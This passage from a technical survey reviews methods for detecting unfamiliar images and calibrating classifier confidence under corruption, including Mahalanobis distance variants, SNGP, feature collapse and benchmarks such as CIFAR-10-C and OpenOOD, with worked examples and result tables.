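More recent work has found a similar divide for a related score. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how much a classifier's output probabilities for an image change when sampled weights replace the trained ones. The paper does not present the score as a Bayesian average, but it rests on the same idea, that plausible networks should disagree about unfamiliar images. It has two versions, and these are their AUROC figures on the OpenOOD benchmark:

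| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Plain confidence | First version (UMAP) | Second version (CCC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 93.9% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3% | 76.9% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.8% | 86.2% | 81.1% |

Both versions did worse than plain confidence on near-OOD images. The first was clearly better on far-OOD images, by more than eight points for CIFAR-100. Sampled networks that share most of their training history may have learned the same features, so they may make the same mistake about a leopard. Separately trained networks differ more, which could be why the deep ensemble did best on the CIFAR pairs.

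The plain-confidence baseline has hardly changed either. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 78.5% for a conventional CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.7% in the 2020 appendix.

Huang's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), combines Bayesian learning with training on unfamiliar images, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar one. Huang treats calibration on familiar images and detection of unfamiliar ones as conflicting goals, a conflict that also appeared in RGPR, and proposes letting the classifier decline to answer when it predicts that its confidence will be badly calibrated. This protects calibration on the images it does classify, but it classifies fewer images.

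Laplace approximations can also fail for numerical reasons. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025) reports that, on most of its small regression datasets, the Laplace baseline diverged about 90% of the time when the network used ReLUs, so the paper used a smooth activation function for that baseline. Those networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units, and the result may not carry over to a last-layer approximation on a large image classifier. But the asymptotic theorems here concern ReLU networks, so they don't cover a network whose ReLUs have been replaced.

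## Distance in feature space: Mahalanobis and SNGP

RGPR's added variance depends mainly on how unusual an image's pixel values are, and a leopard photo's pixel values are as ordinary as a cat photo's. The features in a classifier's last hidden layer may give a better measure. Images of one class usually have similar features even if their pixels differ a lot, so images of an unseen class might have features unlike those of any known class. Detectors based on this idea do well on far-OOD images but have mixed results on near-OOD images.

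### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features φ(x) lie from those of the nearest class. They computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the training features spread around their class means. The score is

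M(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The expression after min_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviation from the class mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. Up to an additive constant, it equals minus twice the log density of a Gaussian centred on the class mean.

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with cats centred at (2, 1) and trucks at (8, 1). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. Images at (4, 1) and (2, 3) both lie 2 units from the cat mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. About 95% of cats lie within a squared distance of 6, so a detector with that threshold accepts (4, 1) and rejects (2, 3).

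Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian features. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities in exactly the softmax form. A softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features, but when Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the nearest class mean, they got about the same accuracy as with the softmax layer.

They also nudged each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which helps to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and combined the scores from several layers with learned weights. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown house numbers, FPR@95 was 67.5% with plain confidence, 45.5% with the distance alone and 3.6% with both additions. AUROC rose from 89.9% to 93.9% to 99.1%.

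Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of these additions on 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset they tested on. When they tuned them on adversarial examples instead, FPR@95 on house numbers rose from 3.6% to 24.2% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and from 8.1% to 58.1% for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

Their main experiments didn't pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The closest test used Tiny ImageNet, small photographs of everyday things, on which the CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 99.5%. In another network, the early layers often separated these photographs better than the last layer. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so low-level differences between the datasets may have helped more than the unfamiliar content.

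The formula also works at infinity. If confidence tends to 1 along a ray, the features in the last hidden layer must grow without bound. They eventually take the form αu + c with u nonzero, so the squared distance to every class mean grows like α² · uᵀΣ⁻¹u. If Σ is invertible, uᵀΣ⁻¹u is positive, so the detector rejects all inputs far enough along any ray to which the overconfidence theorem applies, even though the classifier's confidence there stays close to 1.

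### Directions that all classes share

On near-OOD images the distance can be worse than plain confidence, as Winkens and colleagues had found with their Gaussian detector on a conventionally trained network. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked for the reason by splitting the distance into independent directions:

MD(z) = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d,

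where z is the feature vector, l_d is its deviation from the class mean along the d-th direction, and λ_d is the variance in that direction. Each term averages about 1 for familiar images, however much or little the direction has to do with the classes.

For a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther away than CIFAR-100 images only in the 120 feature-space directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions the two sets looked alike, but those directions still added a large, noisy amount to the total distance.

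Ren and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 1,024 features. The first feature is near −1 for one class and near +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the other 1,023 have the same distribution for all images. Unfamiliar images have a first feature near −3 or +3, eight standard deviations from the closest class, which adds 64 to the squared distance. But the total squared distance averages about 1,024 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 45, and about 1,088 for unfamiliar images, with a standard deviation of 48. The two groups overlap heavily, and they measured an AUROC of 83%.

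Their remedy is to subtract the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to all the training features without regard to class. This Gaussian has mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0, and the relative Mahalanobis distance is

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z).

The subtraction comes from comparing two densities. The log density of a Gaussian is −½ times the squared distance plus a constant, so

log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) = −½ (MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)) + constant.

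A small relative distance therefore means that the image fits class k much better than it fits the training data as a whole. The background covariance Σ_0 equals Σ plus the spread of the class means. In a direction where all the class means are equal, the class and background Gaussians are the same, so their terms cancel. In the simulation, this leaves only the first feature. The relative distance is about 0 for familiar images and about 56 for unfamiliar ones, and AUROC is 100%.

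With real data the gain was smaller. These are the AUROC figures for networks trained from scratch:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Plain confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| DNA of ten classes of bacteria | DNA of other bacteria | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |

Relative Mahalanobis distance beat plain Mahalanobis distance on all three tests, by up to 16 points, but it beat plain confidence by less than one point on the CIFAR pairs. It mainly corrected the errors that the shared directions had caused in the plain distance.

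More training can make the plain distance worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the DNA network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

Subtracting the background also has a drawback, as the two-feature example shows. If cats and trucks are equally common, the background Gaussian has mean (5, 1) and variances 13 and 0.25. The relative distance is 0.92 for the image at (4, 1) and −0.69 for the strange image at (2, 3), so the strange image now counts as the more familiar one. It is strange only in the second feature, which has the same mean and variance in both classes, so that feature's contribution cancels in the subtraction.

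Far-OOD images may differ from the training data in such directions. A single Gaussian fitted to all the training features reportedly detects far-OOD images well, but Ren and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of only 52.9% at detecting CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 classifier.

Ren and colleagues tested the relative distance only on near-OOD data. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested it on both near- and far-OOD data using ImageNet classifiers. For ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, results on the two near-OOD sets were mixed: it lowered FPR@95 from 30.3% to 28.1% on NINCO but raised it from 53.8% to 54.6% on SSB-hard. It raised FPR@95 on every far-OOD set, from 30.4% to 33.2% on textures, from 9.4% to 11.7% on OpenImages-O (varied web photographs), and from 1.4% to 2.0% on iNaturalist (plants).

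### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the features

Müller and Hein also asked why the plain distance works well for some classifiers and badly for others. SwinV2, a transformer with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy, accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images, while an older vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy accepted only 31.3%.

They traced the difference to the length of the feature vector. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one Gaussian have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the length is about 32 and rarely differs from that by more than 2. SwinV2's feature vectors varied far more in length, both within and between classes. The older transformer's features behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts.

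For SwinV2, the detector tended to reject images with long feature vectors and accept those with short ones, whether or not the images were familiar. The two-feature example suggests how this can happen. An image that barely activates the network has features near (0, 0), at a squared distance of about 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5 from the cat mean. With a threshold of 6, the detector accepts it as a cat. Plain black or single-colour pictures often produce such small activations, and Mahalanobis detectors often accept them.

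Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. It needs no retraining. These are the FPR@95 values for SwinV2, including energy, the score that Sharifi and colleagues used:

| Unfamiliar images | Plain confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (near) | 48.2% | 38.3% | 58.2% | 48.2% | 31.3% |
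| SSB-hard (near) | 63.8% | 47.8% | 81.4% | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Textures (far) | 51.7% | 50.9% | 41.5% | 39.7% | 28.7% |
| OpenImages-O (far) | 32.5% | 26.3% | 23.2% | 19.3% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 21.1% | 13.9% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Normalisation helped on all five sets, and by the most percentage points on the near ones. But on SSB-hard, Mahalanobis++ was less than two points better than plain confidence and 14 points worse than energy, which is computed from the logits alone. On the far sets, Mahalanobis++ was 12 to 22 points better than energy.

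Normalisation lowered the average FPR@95 over these five sets from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet classifiers. It failed to help only three of the classifiers, two of which had been trained by the same recipe as the older transformer, whose feature lengths were already regular. Müller and Hein also used 17 sets of simple synthetic images and counted a set as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. SwinV2 failed on ten sets before normalisation and on none afterwards.

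They repeated the comparison on eight CIFAR-100 classifiers, where average FPR@95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. That average mixes CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with house numbers, handwritten digits, scenes and textures, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain was on near-OOD images.

The improved detector behaves worse at infinity. Far along a ray, the features are αu + c, and dividing them by their length gives a vector that tends to u/‖u‖ as α grows. The distance therefore tends to a constant, which may be above or below the threshold. As a result, the improved detector may accept an input scaled up a millionfold, which the original would certainly reject. This hardly matters for pixel values between 0 and 1.

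### SNGP: making confidence depend on distance

A Mahalanobis detector adds a score to a trained classifier without changing its probabilities. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, instead changed the classifier so that its own uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty always increases with an input's distance from that data.

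The SNGP paper motivates distance awareness with a worst-case argument. The correct labels for inputs outside the training distribution are unknown, so the paper derives the prediction with the smallest error under the least favourable labels. The result is the formula that CCU and ProoD use, which requires an estimate of how likely the input is to come from the training distribution.

An ordinary last layer doesn't provide one. Its logits depend on which side of the class boundaries an image's features lie and how far from them, so an image far from all the training data can get a very high confidence. SNGP, short for Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, replaces this layer with a Gaussian process whose kernel is

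k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2),

where h and h′ are the feature vectors of two images. The kernel is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the function's value at a single training point were known exactly, its variance at distance d would be 1 − exp(−d²), or 0.22 at d = 0.5, 0.63 at d = 1 and 0.98 at d = 2. Far from all the training points, every logit returns to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. No class is then favoured, and the average prediction is 1/K.

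RGPR has the same limit but can approach it very slowly, whereas SNGP's last layer reaches it within a few units of distance in feature space. Liu and colleagues approximated the Gaussian process with 1,024 random cosine features, so the limit holds only approximately. They used a Laplace approximation for the weights on those features.

The new layer measures distances between features, so it helps only if distant images have distant features. SNGP therefore also constrains the hidden layers. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, h(x) = x + g(x). If g can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor a < 1, then the block can't bring them closer than 1 − a times their original distance, or push them farther apart than 1 + a times. Through B blocks,

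(1 − a)^B · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)^B · ‖x − x′‖.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g. After each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen cap.

The lower bound can be weak. With a = 0.5 and three blocks it is 0.125, but with a = 0.9 and twelve blocks it is 10⁻¹². The cap is also adjustable, because other parts of the network, such as dropout, change how much the network stretches its inputs, and the proof doesn't cover a cap above 1. No continuous map from the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to a few hundred features can keep all possible images apart. Liu and colleagues rely on real images occupying a much smaller part of pixel space, where they think a network can approximately preserve distances.

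They reported AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, instead of AUROC. A score with no information gets an AUPR equal to the share of images in the positive class. The house-number test set is larger than the CIFAR ones, so the figures for the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable. These are averages over ten training runs of a wide residual network:

| Training set | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | SNGP | Deep ensemble |
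|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 0.781 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.780 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, SNGP closed about 95% of the gap to a perfect score on house numbers, the far test, and about 42% on CIFAR-100, the near test. The far result is weak evidence that measuring distance helped, because every alternative that Liu and colleagues tried scored at least 0.96 there, including dropout, which doesn't measure distance. The near result is better evidence, since SNGP beat a ten-network ensemble while taking 6.3 milliseconds per image instead of 38.1. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, neither of SNGP's components helped without the other on either test.

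Unlike most of the methods above, SNGP made a real gain on near-OOD images, and it did so without training on any outliers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.9%, compared with 96.0% for the ordinary network. But the near-OOD comparison used an uncertainty score that Liu and colleagues chose because it suits distance-aware models, so part of the gain may depend on that choice.

### Feature collapse

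Spectral normalisation is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network gives clearly different images nearly the same features. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two banana-shaped classes of points in a plane and a third, unseen group nearby. An ordinary network mapped the unseen points close to the known ones. Adding only the Gaussian process didn't help, because its inputs were already close together. Adding only spectral normalisation kept the features apart, but the ordinary last layer was still confident far from the data. With both, confidence was low away from the training points.

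Collapse is a natural result of training on labels. Suppose a network has to tell trucks from cats and can use two properties of an image, whether there are wheels and whether the cargo bed is open. Wheels are enough to classify every training image, so the training loss does not reward keeping the second property. A pickup truck and a delivery truck then get the same features.

If two images have the same features, h(x) = h(x′), no score computed from those features can distinguish them. The Mahalanobis distance, the relative distance, the Gaussian process variance and the distance to the nearest training image are all functions of h(x), so each gives both images the same value.

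The same reasoning limits detectors when the collapse is only partial. Let o be the overlap between the feature distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Whatever region of feature space a detector rejects, the share of unfamiliar images in it can exceed the share of familiar images by at most 1 − o. Adding this up over all thresholds gives

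AUROC ≤ 1 − o²/2.

An overlap of 0.8 limits every feature-based detector to an AUROC of 68%, and complete overlap limits it to 50%. To do better, an engineer has to change the features, for example with the contrastive training that Winkens and colleagues used, or take information from elsewhere in the network.

Spectral normalisation doesn't necessarily change the features in a way that helps detect near-OOD images. Its lower bound keeps a pickup truck's features away from those of each training truck in proportion to their distance in the input, but it also keeps the training trucks' features apart from each other. If the pickup truck is no farther from the training trucks than they are from each other, distance still doesn't mark it as new. The bound would help more if it applied to a distance that reflected meaning. Liu and colleagues argue that preserving distances tends to produce features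 that reflect meaning, because it makes the network ignore small pixel changes while keeping larger, meaningful ones. They don't prove this, but the gains on the CIFAR pairs are consistent with it.

Confusing a pickup truck with a truck may also be less serious than the worst-case argument implies. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues say that the uniform prediction is optimal only if the classes are quite different in meaning and the true label of an unfamiliar input is as far as possible from the model's guess. They consider a non-uniform prediction sensible for an unseen class closely related to a known one.

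### Recent evidence on distance and density in embeddings

Newer work generally finds that unfamiliarity in feature space increases from near-OOD to far-OOD images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* measures how sharply the loss curves when the weights change, which a Laplace approximation also uses. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest curvature was 6.1 times as high on near-OOD images as on familiar ones, and 16.9 times as high on far-OOD images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the factors were 2.2 and 7.4, but the average curvature was nearly the same on near- and far-OOD images.

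These figures are for whole datasets, and a difference between averages doesn't guarantee that individual images can be separated. FOLD, the detector built on them, computes the curvature from the last-layer features after dividing them by a power of their length, a partial version of the normalisation in Mahalanobis++. Its average AUROC was 1.6 points higher than that of earlier methods. Because its score depends only on the features, it has the same limit under collapse.

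One way around that limit is to measure distance in the features of a different network. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, stored a separate model's features (embeddings) for ImageNet's training images. They accepted a classifier's prediction on a new image only if enough stored embeddings lay within a set distance of the new image's embedding. To evaluate this filter, they plotted accuracy on the accepted images against the share accepted, and measured the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved.

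The choice of embedding model mattered more than the choice of classifier. On newly collected photographs of ImageNet classes, the filter for one transformer classifier scored 0.45 with embeddings from DINOv2, trained without labels on 142 million images, and 0.19 with those from MobileNetV2, a small network trained on ImageNet's labels. With an earlier DINO model, trained without labels on ImageNet, the filter scored 0.36 to 0.41, depending on the model's size and resolution, so the extra images don't account for the whole difference.

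One would expect this if training on labels discards information that the distance measure depends on. But MobileNetV2 also differs from the larger DINO models in architecture and has far fewer parameters, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The test images all belonged to known classes, so the experiment measured how well distance predicts a classifier's mistakes, not whether it can detect a new class. Kazanskii and Kasianov also tried combining several embedding models, but the combination did worse than the best single model.

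## Corrupted images whose labels are still valid

Most of the methods above aim for a confidence of 1/K on unfamiliar inputs, which is appropriate for a leopard or static. Under covariate shift the original label still applies, as with the blurred dog, so confidence should fall only enough to match the classifier's accuracy.

### Why 1/K is the wrong target

Suppose a ten-class classifier labels 100 blurred photographs and gets 74 right. If it has the same confidence in every photograph, its calibration error (ECE) is the gap between that confidence and 74%. An overconfident 89% gives an ECE of 15%, and a confidence of 74% gives zero. A confidence of 10%, which is ideal for an image that belongs to none of the ten classes, gives 64%, more than four times the ECE at 89%. With confidence that low, a person who reviews every image below 50% would have to check all 100, although the classifier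 labeled most of them correctly.

The Brier score leads to the same conclusion. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), so lower is better. Ten equal probabilities always score 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, whereas an ordinary, overconfident CIFAR-10 classifier scores about 0.40 on corrupted photographs.

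In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out that a model which gives each class its overall frequency, whatever the image, is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. With ten equally common classes, that model would give each class a probability of 10% and be right one time in ten. CCU and ProoD, however, lower a classifier's confidence without changing the class it predicts, so accuracy stays at 74% while confidence falls, and a gap opens between the two.

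Their formula could in principle give the right confidence. If the network's confidence is 99%, an estimated probability of 0.72 that the image is familiar lowers the output to 74%. But neither method trains this estimate to match the classifier's accuracy. A confidence of 1/K is correct only when a corruption has destroyed everything that identifies the class, because accuracy has then fallen to 1/K too.

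### CIFAR-10-C and rotated MNIST

The usual test images come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). They are made by programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), at five levels of severity. For example, Gaussian noise imitates low light, motion blur imitates a moving camera, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied these programs to ImageNet's validation images to make ImageNet-C, and also released a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C. Every corrupted image keeps its original label.

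Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, since the benchmark should measure how a classifier handles corruptions it hasn't seen. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for others. The 75 combinations are not independent tests, though. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping if networks that resist one also tend to resist the other, and argues that the choice of corruptions strongly affects how well a benchmark estimates robustness.

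Rotated MNIST is a simpler test, made by rotating images of handwritten digits by increasing angles. Some labels are no longer valid at large angles, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

Whether a label remains valid also depends on the classifier. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) uses MNIST and SVHN as two domains of one digit-recognition task, so moving from one to the other is a covariate shift. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN's house numbers are far-OOD, and none of its labels fits them.

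### Good calibration on clean images doesn't carry over

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. For CIFAR-10 they trained residual networks on clean photographs and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test set (16 types of corruption, each at five severities).

Ovadia and colleagues tested methods including plain confidence, temperature scaling with a constant fitted on held-out clean images, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They also tested dropout, which switches off random hidden units and averages the predictions of many such reduced networks. Another method was variational inference, which uses a distribution over the weights, like the Laplace approximation, but fits it during training. They tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer alone as well.

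They computed ECE on each corrupted version and published the quartiles. A quarter of the versions had an ECE below the first figure in each row, and a quarter had one above the last:

| Method (CIFAR-10) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
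| Variational inference | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Last-layer variational inference | 5.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% |

Temperature scaling had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but a higher one at the upper quartile, 18.0% against 11.0%. The upper quartile mostly reflects severe corruption, since ECE rose with severity. On ImageNet, the upper-quartile ECE was 16.4% for plain confidence, 12.9% for temperature scaling and 5.3% for the ensemble.

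A single temperature can't work for both clean and damaged images, as a two-class example shows. Suppose a classifier is 99% confident on clean images and right 95% of the time. A temperature of 1.56 corrects this by lowering its confidence to 95%. Now suppose that on blurred images its raw confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 70%. The same temperature lowers that confidence to 87%, which is still 17 points too high. Closing the gap would take a temperature of about 3.5, which would lower confidence on clean images to 79% even though accuracy there is 95%.

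Temperature scaling worsened calibration on the advertising data, where the task was to predict clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated drift by replacing more and more of the categorical features with random values. Median ECE was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% without it.

Size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption, and five networks were enough for most of the ensemble's gain. The ranking of methods varied with the task. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, once the shift was large. Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference difficult to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

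They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images of house numbers, for which a uniform prediction is correct. Temperature scaling gave the most uncertain predictions of any method on these images but did worse than the ensemble on heavily corrupted photographs. A good result on far-OOD images therefore doesn't establish that a classifier's confidence is right on corrupted images of known classes.

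### RGPR on corrupted photographs

Kristiadi and colleagues also tested RGPR, with its cubic added variance, on CIFAR-10-C and averaged the results over all corruptions. The last column of this table is the difference between the two columns before it:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 22.6% | 0.402 | 88.7% | 73.9% | +14.8 |
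| Temperature scaling | 14.7% | 0.378 | 84.2% | 73.9% | +10.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 11.0% | 0.354 | 84.0% | 75.2% | +8.8 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 8.0% | 0.363 | 80.0% | 73.9% | +6.1 |
| RGPR-LL | 7.9% | 0.363 | 79.6% | 73.8% | +5.8 |
| RGPR-OOD | 9.5% | 0.363 | 71.7% | 73.8% | −2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the Bayesian last layer, which cut ECE from 22.6% to 8.0%. The version of RGPR tuned on familiar images (RGPR-LL) lowered it by another 0.1 points, and the version tuned on noise (RGPR-OOD) raised it by 1.5 points. The Brier score was the same for all three methods.

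Another baseline supports this reading. Kristiadi and colleagues added a Gaussian process with the same cubic variance to the ordinary network, without a distribution over its weights. Its ECE was 23.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's. Blur, noise and fog leave pixel values in their normal range, where the cubic term adds little variance. Low contrast moves them towards the average, where the term adds even less.

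RGPR-OOD shows the problem with aiming for a confidence of 1/K. Its mean confidence was within about two percentage points of its accuracy, but its ECE was 9.5%, so it must have been underconfident on some images and overconfident on others. It was probably underconfident on mildly corrupted images, as it was on clean ones, and still overconfident on badly corrupted ones. Tuning on smoothed noise lowers the method's confidence on images with no valid label, but it also lowers confidence somewhat on images that have one.

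On rotated MNIST, RGPR improved on the last-layer approximation at most angles, and the gain was larger when RGPR was tuned on noise. But ECE on upright digits rose from 14.0% to 15.8% with RGPR-LL and to 19.6% with RGPR-OOD. As with the clean CIFAR-10 results, the ordering is more reliable than the exact figures.

The success of the Bayesian last layer seems at odds with the results of Ovadia and colleagues, whose last-layer methods did about as badly as plain confidence. Their variational version treated the weights as independent, while the Laplace approximation keeps some of the correlations between them, which may explain part of the difference. The networks also differed, so these two experiments can't establish why the results differ.

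### Newer classifiers and real-world drift

Recent classifiers are not always overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older architectures with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet. The newer ones were more accurate but underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 3.8%.

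As corruption on ImageNet-C grew more severe, ECE rose for the older models, as Ovadia and colleagues had found, but fell for the newer ones. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which brings the two closer together when a classifier starts out underconfident. The same thing happened on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, where ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

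This is partly because two errors cancel, and removing one can make calibration worse. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 9.4% to 1.6%. For EVA, however, it raised ECE by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5, compared with no scaling. Calibrating such a model on clean images removes underconfidence that had helped offset overconfidence on corrupted ones.

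Simulated fog may not be a good proxy for a natural shift like a change of hospital. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new mammography scanners, different staining of tissue samples, and wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Ensembles also improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall.

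For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task, here pictures of textures, to the data used for calibration after training. An earlier method had combined such images with a temperature that depends on each image's energy score. To separate the two effects, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same textures to simpler calibrators, and the benefit appeared with every calibrator they used. Textures have no valid label in these tasks, so they presumably push the calibrator towards lower confidence in general.

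That is close to what tuning on noise did to RGPR, and it has a similar drawback. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, as in the two-class example. For ensembles, the added textures made this trade-off worse, and calibrating each member on familiar images before averaging worked better.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that, instead of using a single constant, sets a separate temperature for each image according to how far its features lie from their nearest neighbours in the training data. They found that calibration methods designed for shift, including this one, did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones.

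Ensembles have not reliably improved calibration in every field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images under increasingly heavy simulated cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed ECE under cloud. For one model, an ensemble lowered ECE by 2.6 points at cloud severity 3 but raised it by 2.7 points at severity 5. The ensemble members were classifiers trained on the features of one pretrained network, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained each network separately. A Gaussian-process output layer did better under heavy cloud, roughly halving the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

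*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that label every pixel of corrupted street scenes. Whether averaging helped depended on how the members' predictions were combined and which calibration measure was used.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a new training method and reports a lower ECE than most competing methods at every severity of CIFAR-10-C and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100-C. Both datasets use synthetic corruptions, which Roschewitz and colleagues warn may not predict behaviour under natural shifts, so the method's value for a new scanner or camera remains to be tested.

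## Benchmarks that separate near from far: OpenOOD and NINCO

Researchers who propose a detector usually choose the images they test it on. Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. For some earlier methods, researchers had also tuned the settings on the test images, which makes a detector look better than it would be in use.

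OpenOOD is a benchmark in which one team trains the classifiers, fixes the test sets and runs every detector on them. Yang and colleagues released it in 2022 with 35 methods, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to 40 in version 1.5. Both versions report near and far scores separately, and later papers do the same. The supplement to *RankOOD*, for example, has one table of near-OOD results for 35 baselines and another for far-OOD results.

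### How OpenOOD sorts, tunes and scores

Version 1.5 uses these test sets:

| Training set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, textures, Places365 scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four |
| ImageNet, or a 200-class subset of it | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, textures, OpenImages-O |

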